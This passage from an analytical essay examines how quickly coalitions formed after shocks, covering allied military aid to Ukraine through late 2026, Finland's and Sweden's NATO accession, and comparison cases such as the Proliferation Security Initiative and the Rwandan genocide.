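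Allocations are also an imperfect measure. In 2024, nearly everything in the database was due to reach Ukraine within months. Donors have since emptied much of their stockpiles and now order more weapons from factories, which can take years to deliver. Weapons allocated in 2026 will therefore probably take longer to reach Ukraine than those allocated in 2022 did.

Governments' own totals can be looser still. In August 2026 Germany put its support for Ukraine at €100 billion. The Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026) classed only €41.7 billion of this as bilateral aid. The rest was €35.9 billion spent in Germany, mostly on Ukrainian refugees, and €22 billion committed for future years. A breakdown in 24 Канал's *Німеччина витратила понад третину допомоги для України у себе в країні* (2026) shows that the €41.7 billion includes the whole military aid budget for 2026, €11.6 billion,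 and nobody outside the government knew how much of that it had spent. Anews' *Only 40% of Germanys Ukraine aid claim reached Kyiv, study says* (2026), however, treated the full €41.7 billion as money that had already gone to Ukraine.

By the end of August 2026, donors had allocated about €383 billion in military, financial and humanitarian aid, according to Kiel figures in Berliner Zeitung's *Ukraine-Hilfe* (2026). Europe had provided about 62 percent and the United States 30 percent. The balance between them shifted more gradually in military aid because the United States had given so much early on. The table shows cumulative military allocations in billions of euros. The middle row comes from Kyiv Post (2025), and the others come from Bomprezzi and colleagues and Berliner Zeitung.

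| To the end of | Europe | United States | US share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about 42 | 43.1 | 51% |
| April 2025 | 72 | 65 | 47% |
| August 2026 | 114 | 64.6 | 36% |

Germany has given €30.8 billion, more than any other country except the United States, but several smaller countries give far more relative to the size of their economies. Denmark's aid since 2022 is worth almost 3.5 percent of its annual output, against 0.86 percent for Germany, 0.59 percent for the United States and 0.32 percent for France. Japan sends no weapons but, as in the 1991 Gulf War, has contributed money to a war far from home. It gave €3.9 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than any other country except Germany.

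### The United States steps back

Austin chaired his last meeting on 9 January 2025, eleven days before Donald Trump returned to office. Britain and Germany led the group from the next meeting, on 12 February. In early March, after a public quarrel with Zelensky in the White House, Trump stopped military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week. Weapons that Biden had approved kept arriving afterwards, but Trump approved almost nothing new. According to Zaikova's *Military aid to Ukraine from the US in 2025 decreased by 99%*, American military aid had averaged €17.3 billion a year. Kiel recorded one package in 2025, worth €0.4 billion, and none in the first eight months of 2026.

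Other governments had prepared for this. Since September 2023, members of the Contact Group had been forming "capability coalitions", in which a few countries take charge of one need, such as drones, artillery or mine clearance. The drone coalition, led by Latvia and Britain, had sent Ukraine more than 215,000 drones by the summer of 2026. In January 2025, eight of the coalitions approved plans running to 2027. NATO had also created a command in Wiesbaden, Germany, to coordinate deliveries and training, partly because its members feared that the United States would stop leading.

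European military aid in 2025 was 67 percent above its average for the previous three years, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026). The increase did not quite replace the American share, and total military aid was 13 percent below its average for the same three years. Germany, Britain, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands provided most of the European aid.

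Money could not buy a substitute for some American weapons, above all the interceptors for Patriot air defence systems. In July 2025 NATO and the United States therefore set up the Prioritised Ukraine Requirements List (PURL). NATO's top commander in Europe puts together packages of equipment that Ukraine needs, other governments volunteer to pay for them, and the United States supplies them, mostly from its own stocks. By July 2026 those governments had raised almost $8 billion. According to Ukraine's mission to NATO, the scheme supplied around 90 percent of the Patriot interceptors that Ukraine received that summer.

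The United States was the coalition's pivotal state, in Henke's terms, but under PURL it sells arms to a coalition that others lead. The arrangement resembles the Gulf War, when allies covered most of the extra American costs, but in 1991 the United States also did most of the fighting. PURL still gives Washington a good deal of influence. American stocks of precision munitions ran low in 2026, and Ukraine has to compete for them with American forces elsewhere.

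### The coalition of the willing

In March 2025 Britain and France started a separate group, known as the coalition of the willing. Its main purpose is to guarantee Ukraine's security after a ceasefire, partly by stationing a multinational force in the country. In September 2025 French President Emmanuel Macron said 26 countries had agreed to contribute to such a force or support it in other ways.

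This promise is conditional, like the sanctions that European governments agreed to in the winter before the invasion. There was no ceasefire by November 2026, so none of the 26 had yet had to send soldiers to Ukraine under the plan. It is hard to tell how many would. Nearly all the main arms donors of 2025 belong to the group, but putting their own troops near Russia's carries very different risks from giving weapons to an army at war.

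### Late 2026

Boris Pistorius of Germany and Wes Streeting of Britain chaired the Contact Group's 37th meeting, held in Brussels on 17 November 2026. According to IRTAFAX's *Захист неба та українські дрони*, fifteen countries announced aid, but the list mixed new packages with old ones. Germany, for example, confirmed €1 billion it had already announced. Among the new offers, Denmark promised €645 million and Britain £240 million for air defence, with deliveries to begin in mid-December.

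The group now meets less often, every 56 days on average compared with every 41 days under American leadership. This may just be because officials settle more of the work in the capability coalitions or at the NATO command in Wiesbaden.

Funding for 2027 is partly in place. At a summit in Ankara in July 2026, NATO's members promised €70 billion for Ukraine's defence in 2026 and at least as much in 2027. UA.News' *At the Ramstein meeting, the United Kingdom called on its partners* (2026) reported that Streeting still asked the group in November to guarantee support through 2027. Belgium, Lithuania and Estonia had already set out what they planned to give.

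### Whether institutions have replaced the shock

Plenty of evidence suggests that the urgency of 2022 has faded. Congress took 19 days to pass its first Ukraine aid law and eight months to pass its fifth. The number of countries funding a Czech scheme that buys artillery shells for Ukraine fell from 18 to nine in 2026, after a new Czech government stopped contributing, though some of the others that left now buy shells directly. Eastern Europe's share of European military aid dropped from 17 percent in 2022 to 2 percent in 2025. A February 2026 commentary from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, is titled *International support to Ukraine is insufficient and declining*.

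The Eastern European figure is the most surprising, since balance-of-threat theory predicts that Russia's neighbours will do the most. Poland was one of the two largest European donors of arms in the first months, but Bomprezzi and colleagues found little sign of large Polish deliveries by early 2024. They warn that Poland publishes little about its aid, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. Poland had also given away much of what it could spare. It was spending heavily on its own forces, which is another form of balancing, so it may have felt just as threatened as before.

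There is a case that the institutional routines set up since 2022 kept aid going. In the first year, governments relied on one-off announcements and rushed bills. By 2024 many had put aid into their budgets for several years ahead, and some had backed this with laws. The Contact Group also survived the departure of the state that founded it and changes of leader in Britain and Germany. Military aid in the first half of 2026 was close to its 2025 level, according to the Kiel Institute.

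However, institutions alone don't explain why European aid rose so sharply in 2025. American withdrawal was probably a second shock, felt mainly in Europe. The Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support Europe largely fills the US aid withdrawal* (2025) reported that European governments allocated more in March and April 2025, just after the quarrel in the White House, than in any other two months of the war. In July and August, monthly military aid from all donors was 43 percent below its level in the first half of the year. This suggests that alarm raised aid only briefly, but two months of figures can't establish that because large packages arrive irregularly.

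The war also never stopped. Russia was still bombing Ukrainian cities in late 2026, and governments had good reason to fear it with or without a committee to coordinate their response. That fear may explain why the Nordic countries, including new NATO members Finland and Sweden, give so much and Italy and Spain so little, although all of them could use the same institutions. In 2025, Northern Europe provided about a third of European military aid with 8 percent of the donors' combined economic output, while Southern Europe provided 3 percent of the aid with 19 percent of the output.

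Institutions probably helped most with governments that already wanted to give, by letting them plan years ahead and providing a forum for Ukraine's requests. They did much less to stop a government that wanted to leave. The United States had led the Contact Group and helped lead its coalitions for aircraft and artillery, yet it could stop giving without breaking any obligation to the other members. The EU's procedures were more binding, but they allowed opponents inside the bloc to delay aid that its leaders had already agreed on. The €90 billion loan to Ukraine was held up this way until April 2026, the month in which Viktor Orban lost Hungary's election. In May and June, EU institutions allocated nearly €11 billion, most of it from the loan.

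## Finland and Sweden join NATO, 2022 to 2024

Finland and Sweden responded to the war by joining NATO, a step much harder to reverse than sending arms. Sweden had stayed out of alliances for about two centuries, and Finland had been neutral or non-aligned since early in the Cold War. They applied together on 18 May 2022, 83 days after Russia's invasion. Finland became a member on 4 April 2023, 404 days after the invasion, and Sweden on 7 March 2024, 742 days after it.

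### How far opinion moved

For most of three decades, fewer than 30 percent of Finns wanted to join NATO. EVA, a Finnish think tank that has asked about membership every year since 1998, recorded a low of 14 percent in 2012. Support was still only 26 percent in the autumn of 2021, according to EVA's *There has been a sharp increase in support for NATO membership* (2021).

Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, polled Finns on NATO membership from 23 to 25 February 2022, so some people may have answered before the invasion began. Even so, 53 percent were in favour (AFP, *Most Finns favour NATO membership in 'historic' shift*, 2022). Two weeks later, support was 62 percent (AFP, *Finnish support for joining NATO hits record 62%*, 2022).

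Swedish opinion moved later and less steeply. The longest Swedish series comes from the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg. Bjereld and Oscarsson (2023), in *Jordskred i svensk Nato-opinion efter Rysslands invasion av Ukraina*, compare it with polls taken during the spring by two commercial firms, Kantar and Novus.

| Country | Pollster and date | Question or statement | For | Against |
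|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | EVA, September–October 2021 | Finland should join NATO | 26% | 40% |
| Finland | Yle, 23–25 February 2022 | Should Finland become a member of the military alliance NATO? | 53% | 28% |
| Finland | EVA, 4–15 March 2022 | Finland should join NATO | 60% | 19% |
| Finland | Yle, published 14 March 2022 | Same as in February | 62% | 16% |
| Finland | Yle, 4–6 May 2022 | Same as in February | 76% | 12% |
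| Sweden | SOM, autumn 2021 | Sweden should apply for membership of NATO | 29% | 29% |
| Sweden | Kantar, early March 2022 | Do you think Sweden should join NATO? | 49% | not given |
| Sweden | Novus, April 2022 | Do you think Sweden should become a member of the military alliance NATO? | 51% | not given |
| Sweden | SOM, autumn 2022 | Sweden should become a member of NATO | 64% | 14% |

The Swedish rows are not strictly comparable. SOM lets people call the proposal neither good nor bad, which lowers the figures in both columns, and it had to change the question's wording in 2022 because Sweden had already applied. Even so, SOM had never before recorded a shift as large as this one, 35 points, between two annual surveys on any political issue.

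The change in opinion also lasted, which is unusual. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Swedish support for nuclear power first fell by 15 to 20 points, but the drop in that year's SOM survey was only six points. Support for NATO did not swing back in this way. In Finland, EVA (2023) found that 82 percent would vote for membership in a referendum.

### Why earlier wars had changed so little

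Since 2005, an advisory board at Finland's defence ministry has asked Finns, "In your opinion, should Finland seek membership in NATO?" *Public opinion and NATO* (Weckman, 2023) compared the answers before and after Russia's war with Georgia, its annexation of Crimea and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, adjusting for age, sex, education, party and place of residence. The increase in support after the war with Georgia just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058), though more people became unsure. The increase after Crimea was significant but soon faded. The increase after the 2022 invasion was much larger than either.

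Finnish politicians had taken Russia's earlier wars as reasons to stay out of NATO. Forsberg (2023), in *Four rounds of the Finnish NATO debate*, recalls that Prime Minister Matti Vanhanen thought the Georgian war might show that NATO could not defend small states. After Russia annexed Crimea, Foreign Minister Erkki Tuomioja argued that EU membership and partnership with NATO were enough. There was also a reasonable argument that applying during a crisis would provoke Russia about as much as membership would deter it. Voters opposed membership partly because leading politicians did, so most parties avoided the subject.

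Swedish support for joining NATO first rose sharply before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In January 2013 the head of the armed forces, Sverker Göranson, said that Sweden could hold out against an attack for about a week before it needed help. Support rose from 18 percent in 2012 to 29 percent in the autumn of 2013. It was 31 percent in the autumn after the annexation, reached 38 percent in 2015, and was back at 29 percent by 2017. Göranson's remark seems to have moved opinion at least as much as the annexation did.

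Forsberg (2024), in *Bottom-up foreign policy?*, attributes the shift in Finnish opinion on NATO in 2022 to four conditions. First, opposition to membership had been widespread but shallow. Second, in December 2021 Russia had demanded that NATO stop admitting members, which challenged Finland's freedom to apply. Third, the invasion of Ukraine reminded Finns of the Winter War, which began when the Soviet Union attacked Finland in 1939. Fourth, Finland has a tradition of consensus in foreign policy, so once most people supported joining, few continued to oppose it.

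The Russian demand matters because Finns had seen no need to apply to NATO while Moscow accepted their right to do so. In an earlier article, *Finland and Sweden's Move to NATO*, Forsberg (2022) argued that opinion would probably not have changed so dramatically without both the demand and a full-scale war. The demand had done little by itself, since a Helsingin Sanomat poll in January, after the demand but before the invasion, put support for membership at just 28 percent. It is impossible to observe whether the invasion would have been enough without the demand.

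### Who moved first, voters or leaders

Finnish voters moved toward NATO membership before their leaders did. In February 2022, President Sauli Niinistö expected no quick decision, and the Social Democrats, who led the governments of both Finland and Sweden, had no plans to join. By mid-March, 60 percent of Finns wanted a decision before the end of the year. According to EVA's *Russia's invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns* (2022), 48 percent would support membership even if the country's leaders did not.

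Niinistö then began what he called "a process", without saying where it would end. He consulted President Biden, NATO's secretary general and the Swedish prime minister, Magdalena Andersson, while Finnish party leaders coordinated informally at home. The government wanted to judge the reaction before committing itself, so the report it gave parliament in April recommended membership only implicitly. The reaction was favourable, and on 17 May parliament backed an application by 188 votes to 8.

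Tiilikainen, in *Finlands väg till Nato*, calls this pressure from below exceptional in a country with a strong belief in authority on foreign policy. Weckman, in *The formation of security policy attitudes in Finland*, thinks Finland might never have decided to join without the polls. That is plausible, but membership already had influential supporters. Many civil servants, officers and security experts had favoured it since the 2000s, and the National Coalition Party, one of the largest parties, had supported it since 2006. They had lacked the backing of a majority of the public.

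The defence researcher Oscar Jonsson told Euronews (2022) that Sweden had three traditional "vetoes" on membership: public opinion, Finland and the Social Democrats. The Social Democrats had made non-alignment part of their identity, and at their congress in November 2021 Defence Minister Peter Hultqvist guaranteed that he would never take part in an application. On 8 March 2022, Andersson said that applying would further destabilise Europe. Hultqvist agreed with her the next day but added that one should "never say never".

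At this stage, Finland influenced Swedish opinion more than the war did. Support for NATO membership in Kantar's polls had jumped to 49 percent in early March, then slipped to about 41 percent after Andersson's warning. It recovered in April, after Finland's prime minister, Sanna Marin, had called for a quick decision. The dip may have been a response to Andersson's warning, or the initial alarm may have been wearing off. The recovery is easier to explain, because if Finland joined, Sweden and Russia would be the only Baltic Sea countries outside NATO. Andersson later said that this would leave Sweden in a "vulnerable position", according to The Week's *Sweden joins Finland in signaling imminent NATO bid*.

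Hultqvist said he changed his mind at 8:15 on the morning of 11 April, in a bug-proof room at the defence ministry. *Why Sweden's Social Democrats U-Turned on NATO* (2022), a critical article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, reports that his party began an internal discussion on 22 April and criticises the party for never giving members a vote. Some members asked for a special congress, but the leadership refused. A cross-party working group reported on 13 May that the alternatives to NATO were unrealistic, although the Left and Green parties dissented. The Social Democrats' board approved an application two days later.

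Finnish voters seem to have led their politicians on NATO membership, but the evidence on who led in Sweden is more mixed. Support among Social Democratic voters rose from 19 to 63 percent between the two SOM surveys, by similar amounts among strong and weak supporters. Bjereld and Oscarsson take this as an indirect sign that most voters followed the party. But 51 percent of the party's voters already favoured membership in Kantar's poll by 30 April, two weeks before the party board decided. The Sweden Democrats, a right-wing populist party, had also changed sides, which created a majority in parliament for applying. The Social Democrats would have had to campaign against that majority in the September election if they had stayed opposed.

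Sweden's decision also had older roots. Four centre-right parties had endorsed membership between 1999 and 2015. Sweden's armed forces had shrunk by about 90 percent since the Cold War, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS's article *From Isolationist Neutrality to Allied Solidarity* (2022). The article describes non-alignment as part of the national identity and finds the lack of protest surprising. Swedish Defence University's *How the Social Democrats' rapid shift on NATO affected Swedish identity* (2024) attributes this to the fact that, by the spring of 2022, non-alignment was no longer central to how Swedes saw their country.

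### Ratification, and the two governments that held it up

NATO admits a country by adding a protocol to its founding treaty. Every existing member must ratify the protocol, usually after a vote in parliament, so any of the 30 members in 2022 could block either applicant.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15 May 2022 | Finland's leaders and Sweden's Social Democrats decide in favour of applying |
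| 83 | 18 May 2022 | Finland and Sweden submit their applications together |
| 124 | 28 June 2022 | Turkey drops its first objection after signing a memorandum with both |
| 131 | 5 July 2022 | NATO's members sign the accession protocols in Brussels |
| 215 | 27 September 2022 | Slovakia's parliament becomes the 28th to approve both countries |
| 396 | 27 March 2023 | Hungary's parliament approves Finland |
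| 399 | 30 March 2023 | Turkey's parliament approves Finland |
| 404 | 4 April 2023 | Finland joins |
| 698 | 23 January 2024 | Turkey's parliament approves Sweden |
| 732 | 26 February 2024 | Hungary's parliament approves Sweden |
| 742 | 7 March 2024 | Sweden joins |

The first 28 approvals took 84 days from the signing, which was very quick by NATO's standards. The two previous entrants, Montenegro and North Macedonia, joined 382 and 415 days after signing their protocols. Finland joined after 273 days and Sweden after 611.

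President Recep Tayyip Erdogan of Turkey wanted both countries, especially Sweden, to act against Kurdish groups. He accused them of refusing to deport people whom Turkey regarded as members of the PKK, a Kurdish militant organisation that the EU and United States also class as terrorist. In the June memorandum, Finland and Sweden promised to withhold support from certain Kurdish organisations, tighten their terrorism laws and cooperate with Turkey on counterterrorism. Sweden amended its constitution to allow stricter terrorism laws, but its courts would not extradite people just because Turkey asked. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's new prime minister, said in January 2023 that "Turkey wants things that Sweden can't and won't give."

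That same month, protesters in Stockholm hung an effigy of Erdogan from a lamp post, and a far-right politician burned a Quran outside the Turkish embassy. Erdogan then said he might accept Finland without Sweden. In February, a retired Finnish ambassador predicted in *In it Together?* (Suominen 2023) that the two countries would stay together unless the security situation changed drastically, but Finland joined without Sweden within two months.

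Erdogan also wanted F-16 fighter jets from the United States, where members of Congress had linked the sale to Sweden's accession. Washington approved a $23 billion sale three days after the Turkish parliament's vote in January 2024. Hungary's demands were vaguer. Its government complained that Swedish politicians had insulted Hungarian democracy, and it put off the vote for more than a year and a half. Kristersson visited Budapest on 23 February 2024 and announced that Hungary would buy four more Swedish Gripen fighters. Hungary's parliament approved Sweden's entry three days later.

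In a comment for the Atlantic Council's *When will Sweden and Finland join NATO?* (2022, updated until the last vote), Christopher Skaluba attributed part of the delay to Erdogan's and Viktor Orban's relations with Vladimir Putin. He may be right, but ordinary bargaining explains most of the delay. Turkey, like some of the states that Washington recruited in 1990, had something that others urgently needed and could hold out for concessions. Skaluba also suggested that a decision can be more effective when allies work through their disputes beforehand. That is harder to accept here, because the disputes were about Kurdish exiles, insults and fighter jets, and settling them did nothing for the defence of the Baltic.

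Comparing Finland and Sweden gives an unusually clean estimate of how long a veto player can delay a coalition. The two countries applied on the same day after the same invasion, and the same 28 parliaments approved both, yet Sweden joined 338 days after Finland. That gap understates the delay, since Turkey and Hungary held up Finland as well. Counting from the 28th approval, Turkey and Hungary accounted for 189 of the 404 days between Finland's application and its accession, and 527 of Sweden's 742, including a few days of formalities. The Quran burning and effigy made Sweden's case harder, but they would have mattered little if Turkey had lacked a veto.

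### What the two countries had prepared since the 1990s

Finland and Sweden had worked with NATO for 28 years when they applied to join in 2022. Both joined its Partnership for Peace, a programme for countries outside the alliance, in 1994. They adopted NATO's equipment and communications standards and served in its operations, including in Afghanistan. From 2013 Sweden took part in NATO's most advanced exercises, which rehearsed the defence of member states. In 2014 both countries signed agreements on hosting NATO forces sent to help them in a crisis.

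NATO therefore had little to find out about either country. In January 2022 its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had said they could join "very quickly" if they applied (Euronews, 2022). The accession talks, in which a candidate confirms that it can meet the obligations of membership, took a single day. Finland had also kept conscription and could field 280,000 troops in wartime. In December 2021 it had chosen the American F-35 as its next fighter.

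Finland had prepared politically as well. In a 1995 report, the government said it was not seeking new defence arrangements but would reconsider if the country's surroundings changed fundamentally. Later governments turned this into an explicit "NATO option" and repeated it in successive reviews. The option was partly a way to avoid deciding whether to join, but in 2022 it allowed politicians who had opposed membership for years to say they were applying existing policy to new circumstances. Sweden's Social Democrats had rejected such an option, so they had to reverse their position outright.

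Finland and Sweden's long partnership with NATO explains why the alliance could process their applications so fast, but not why they applied in 2022. Nearly all of that partnership was in place by 2014, when neither government applied.

### The months without a guarantee

NATO's promise of collective defence, Article 5 of its treaty, covers only full members. From May 2022 Russia knew that Finland and Sweden intended to join, but an attack on them would not yet have obliged NATO to respond. Finland was in this position for nearly 11 months and Sweden for almost 22.

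Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, model this kind of interval. They ask why an adversary that sees an alliance forming against it rarely attacks before the alliance is complete. Their model has three states: a defender that offers an alliance, a partner that wants to join, and a target that the alliance would weaken. In each period the defender and partner try to complete the alliance and succeed with probability *r*. The partner then offers the target a division of whatever they dispute. The target can accept the offer or go to war, and a war before completion stops the alliance.

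Let *w* be the share the target expects to get by fighting before the alliance is complete, and *w′* the smaller share it expects afterwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that states give to the next period compared with this one. A peaceful bargain is possible if

(1 − δ)(1 − *w*) ≥ δ*r*(*w* − *w′*)

The left side is the most the partner can offer to keep the peace. If it gives up everything in dispute for one period, the target gains 1 − *w* more than it would by fighting. The right side is the target's expected loss from waiting, which is the size of the coming power shift multiplied by the chance that it happens in the next period. When the shift is too large or too likely to come soon, no offer is big enough, and the target attacks if the first attempt to complete the alliance fails. The probability of war is therefore 1 − *r*.

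In an invented example where *w* is 0.5, *w′* is 0.3 and δ is 0.9, a bargain is possible as long as *r* is no higher than about 0.28. At *r* = 0.2 there is no war. At 0.3 the probability of war is 70 percent, because the target has reason to attack and will usually have time to do it. At 0.9 it is only 10 percent, because the alliance is usually complete before the target can act. War is most likely when an alliance forms just fast enough to give its target a reason to attack.

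The model's remedy is to go slower, build a weaker alliance or pay the target off. Benson and Smith's main example is the entry of East German territory into NATO in 1990, which Moscow accepted in return for large loans and limits on troops. In a summary for the journal that published their article, they cite Russia's invasion of Georgia, which hoped to join NATO, as a case where the target of the alliance attacked.

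This version of the paper dates from a year before Russia invaded Ukraine, so applying it to Finland and Sweden goes beyond its own cases. The two applications seemed at first to fall in the dangerous range. Finland has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, and its entry would bring NATO closer to the nuclear submarines based near Murmansk. Accession was expected to be quick, but it stalled. Neither applicant offered Russia compensation or attached conditions to its application, although Sweden's Social Democrats said they would oppose nuclear weapons and permanent NATO bases on Swedish soil.

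Russia did not attack, and one good reason, based on the model, is that its army was busy. By the autumn of 2022, European defence officials believed that Russia had sent to Ukraine as many as four-fifths of the troops who had faced Finland and the Baltic states. An attacker with few troops to spare has a low *w* and loses less when an alliance forms. If *w* falls to 0.3 and *w′* to 0.2 in the example, a bargain is possible up to an *r* of about 0.78, so the same accession is much less likely to cause a war.

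The other reason is that several allies gave assurances before the treaty covered Finland and Sweden. Boris Johnson visited both capitals the week before the two countries applied and committed Britain to defending them if Russia attacked, according to The Economist's *Signing up*. Sweden said it had American assurances for the period before membership, BNN Bloomberg's *Finnish support for NATO membership jumps to 76% in latest poll* (2022) reported, and France and Germany also gave guarantees. These promises had less force than Article 5, but in the model they reduced both what Russia could expect to gain from an early attack and the size of the power shift an attack could prevent.

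A third possibility is that the Kremlin never regarded the change as very large. Putin said on 16 May 2022 that the two countries' entry posed no direct threat, but that Russia would respond if NATO moved military infrastructure there. He may have been making the best of something he couldn't stop, or he may have assumed for years that NATO would help Finland and Sweden in a war. The lack of an attack doesn't show which explanation is right, because wars of this kind are rare anyway. The war in Ukraine was probably the most important factor, since Russia was short of troops there and could hardly have opened a second front. If so, the invasion that persuaded Finland and Sweden to apply also made it safer for them to do so.

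### Military integration since accession

Membership gave both countries a binding guarantee at once, but joining NATO's defence plans and command structure took longer. A year after Finland joined, the Finnish Institute of International Affairs study *NATO's new northern direction* (2024) still described the country's adaptation as ongoing.

The direct cost of joining was low because much of what membership required was already in place. The University of Helsinki (2023) estimated Finland's extra spending on NATO's common budget and on staff for NATO headquarters at €70 million to €100 million, compared with a defence budget of $6.3 billion in 2022. Sweden had more to catch up on. It spent 1.3 percent of GDP on defence in 2022 and reached NATO's 2 percent target in 2024, two years ahead of its 2026 goal.

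Both countries signed agreements in December 2023 that give American forces access to bases, 15 in Finland and 17 in Sweden. In early 2025 Sweden sent about 550 soldiers to a Canadian-led NATO brigade in Latvia. It has also agreed to lead a NATO land force in Finland, which would start with a small staff and grow in a crisis. NATO opened a headquarters for land operations in Mikkeli, in south-eastern Finland, in 2025. That December NATO moved Finland, Sweden and Denmark under its command in Norfolk, Virginia, which was already responsible for Norway, so that one headquarters could plan the defence of the whole Nordic region.

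The move to Norfolk came 32 months after Finland joined and 21 months after Sweden did. Neither was defenceless in the meantime, since Finland in particular could already mobilise a large army and both had trained with NATO for years. Both were unusually well-prepared applicants, yet they took much longer to fit into the alliance's commands than to decide to join it.

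## Whether speed requires a sudden, visible shock

The table below compares the cases from 1990 to 2024 and adds two that help test how much a shock matters. No attack preceded the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), a 2003 agreement to intercept shipments connected with weapons of mass destruction. In Rwanda in 1994, the genocide began with a single event, but UN reinforcements arrived only after it was over.

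| Case | Shock (day 0) | Days to declaration | Days to binding commitment | Days to working capability | Preparation | Pivotal state | Veto players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War | Invasion of Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | 4 | 4 (sanctions) | 168 (attack on Iraq) | US command for the region | United States | Permanent members of the Security Council |
| Rwanda | President's plane crashes, 6 April 1994 | 41 | none | about 110 | Small UN force in the country | none | Permanent members of the Security Council |
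| Iraq War | none | no day 0 | no day 0 | no day 0 | US forces in the Gulf | United States | Turkey's parliament |
| PSI | none; plan announced 31 May 2003 | 96 | none | no new forces needed | Existing US alliances | United States | none |
| Georgia | War with Russia, 7 August 2008 | 25 (EU postpones talks) | no sanctions | no sanctions | none | none | Every EU government |
| Crimea | Seizure of parliament building, 27 February 2014 | 152 | 154 | 155 | Drafts from March | none | 28 EU governments |
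| Export controls on Russia | Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | 0 | within days | partial after two years | Three months of talks | United States | 27 EU governments |
| Freeze on Russia's reserves | same | 2 | 4 | 4 | Contacts, but no agreed text | shared | 27 EU governments |
| Arms for Ukraine | same | 61 | none | about 80 (howitzers) to 892 (F-16s) | Intelligence ties since 2014 | United States until 2025 | Governments that license re-exports |
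| Finland and Sweden in NATO | same | 83 | 404 and 742 | about 1,400 (joint Nordic command) | Partnership since 1994 | none | 30 NATO members |

Comparing the stages within a row is safer than ranking the cases by any one column, because the tasks differ so much. Freezing a central bank's money takes a legal text and the cooperation of some financial institutions, while attacking the Iraqi army took hundreds of thousands of troops.

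### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The claim that speed requires a shock could mean that a shock is necessary, so no coalition forms quickly without one. People sometimes go on to assume that a shock is also sufficient, so a coalition will form quickly whenever one occurs. A more modest claim is that a shock shortens some stages, such as the decision to act, and leaves the others about as long as before.

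The Gulf War, the sanctions of 2022 and the Nordic accessions can't establish that fast coalitions require a shock, because they are the obvious examples of governments moving quickly after an invasion. Suppose that twenty coalitions had formed within 100 days since 1990, and that only five of them followed an invasion. A researcher who studied only those five would find an invasion every time and miss the fifteen cases that refute the claim.

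A proper test would start from a list of all fast coalitions, whatever prompted them. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list, partly because governments hide the date they began to bargain. But a single fast coalition that clearly formed without a shock would be enough to show that a shock isn't necessary.

Testing whether a shock is enough to produce a fast coalition requires looking for the opposite cases, in which a shock occurred but no coalition formed in time. These cases are easy to overlook because a coalition that never formed leaves little to study.

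### Agreement without an attack

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in Kraków, Poland, on 31 May 2003. According to USINFO's *White House Statement, Fact Sheet on Proliferation Security* (2003), officials from the participating countries met in Madrid on 12 June and in Brisbane on 9–10 July. On 4 September, in Paris, they released a joint statement of principles for intercepting cargoes. According to the White House's *Statement on Proliferation Security Initiative* (2003), the PSI had eleven participants, including France and Germany, although both had opposed the invasion of Iraq that spring.

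The eleven countries took 96 days from the announcement to agree on a text. The EU took 154 days in 2014 to adopt economic sanctions on Russia, even though Russia had annexed part of Ukraine. So countries can declare a coalition fairly quickly without an attack, at least if it requires little of them.

The PSI required little of its participants. Its principles were not a treaty, and each government could decide case by case whether to stop a ship. The United States' ten partners were all its allies, so they had worked together for years. None of them had to give up as much trade as the 2022 export controls required, or send soldiers to face a hostile army.

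Counting from Bush's announcement also understates how long the principles took, because American officials must have worked on the plan beforehand. In December 2002, Spanish sailors had boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, and the United States let the ship go because it had no legal grounds to seize the cargo. Counting from that incident, the principles took about nine months. The incident was a small shock, with no victims and little public alarm, but it showed officials a specific gap they could close.

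The PSI is therefore decent evidence that, without a large shock, governments can reach a non-binding agreement that requires little of them, but not that they would quickly accept a binding one that requires a lot. The closest case in the table is the work on export controls in the winter of 2021–22. European governments settled the details before the invasion, but they had agreed to impose the controls only if Russia attacked.

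### A shock without a timely coalition

A later United Nations inquiry dated the start of the genocide in Rwanda to 6 April 1994, when a plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana crashed. Over about 100 days, Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. Human Rights Watch describes the slaughter as well publicised, but found that other governments took three weeks to begin recognising it as genocide and three months to send troops to stop it.

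The UN had a small peacekeeping force in Rwanda when the killing began. Belgium withdrew its contingent after Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and on day 15 the Security Council voted to shrink the force. On day 23, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali acknowledged that the killing of civilians was distinct from the civil war between the government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mostly Tutsi rebel army. He then asked for 5,500 troops.

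When the Council debated the request on day 35, President Bill Clinton said the United States would give money and logistical help but no personnel, according to Kwibuka's *11 May 1994*, a page from Rwanda's official commemoration of the genocide. Some governments feared being drawn into the civil war, as UN forces had recently been in Somalia. The Council approved the troops on day 41, but Kwibuka's *17 May 1994* notes that no soldiers were available. The troops arrived in late July, after the Patriotic Front had defeated the government and the genocide had ended.

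Boutros-Ghali had warned that the expanded mission might need three months. According to a contemporary summary on vLex, a legal database, he complained that no government with the necessary capacity had offered fully trained and equipped units, and that most of the offers he received came with conditions. The UN had a resolution and a troop total, but it had no army of its own and no state was willing to lead.

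The UN inquiry into the Rwandan genocide, in a summary on ReliefWeb, blamed a persistent lack of political will among member states. This is surely right, but it nearly restates what happened. Distance from danger explains more, because the genocide threatened few of the governments that could have sent a well-equipped brigade. After Somalia, those governments also had recent reason to expect casualties and public anger.

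France's intervention shows that much of the delay came from the lack of a willing leader. In June, France offered to send a force, the Security Council authorised it on day 77, and French troops entered Rwanda within two days. By then the killers had murdered most of their victims, and many people distrusted France's motives because it had supported Habyarimana's government. But the speed of the deployment makes it hard to believe that geography or transport alone kept everyone else away for three months.

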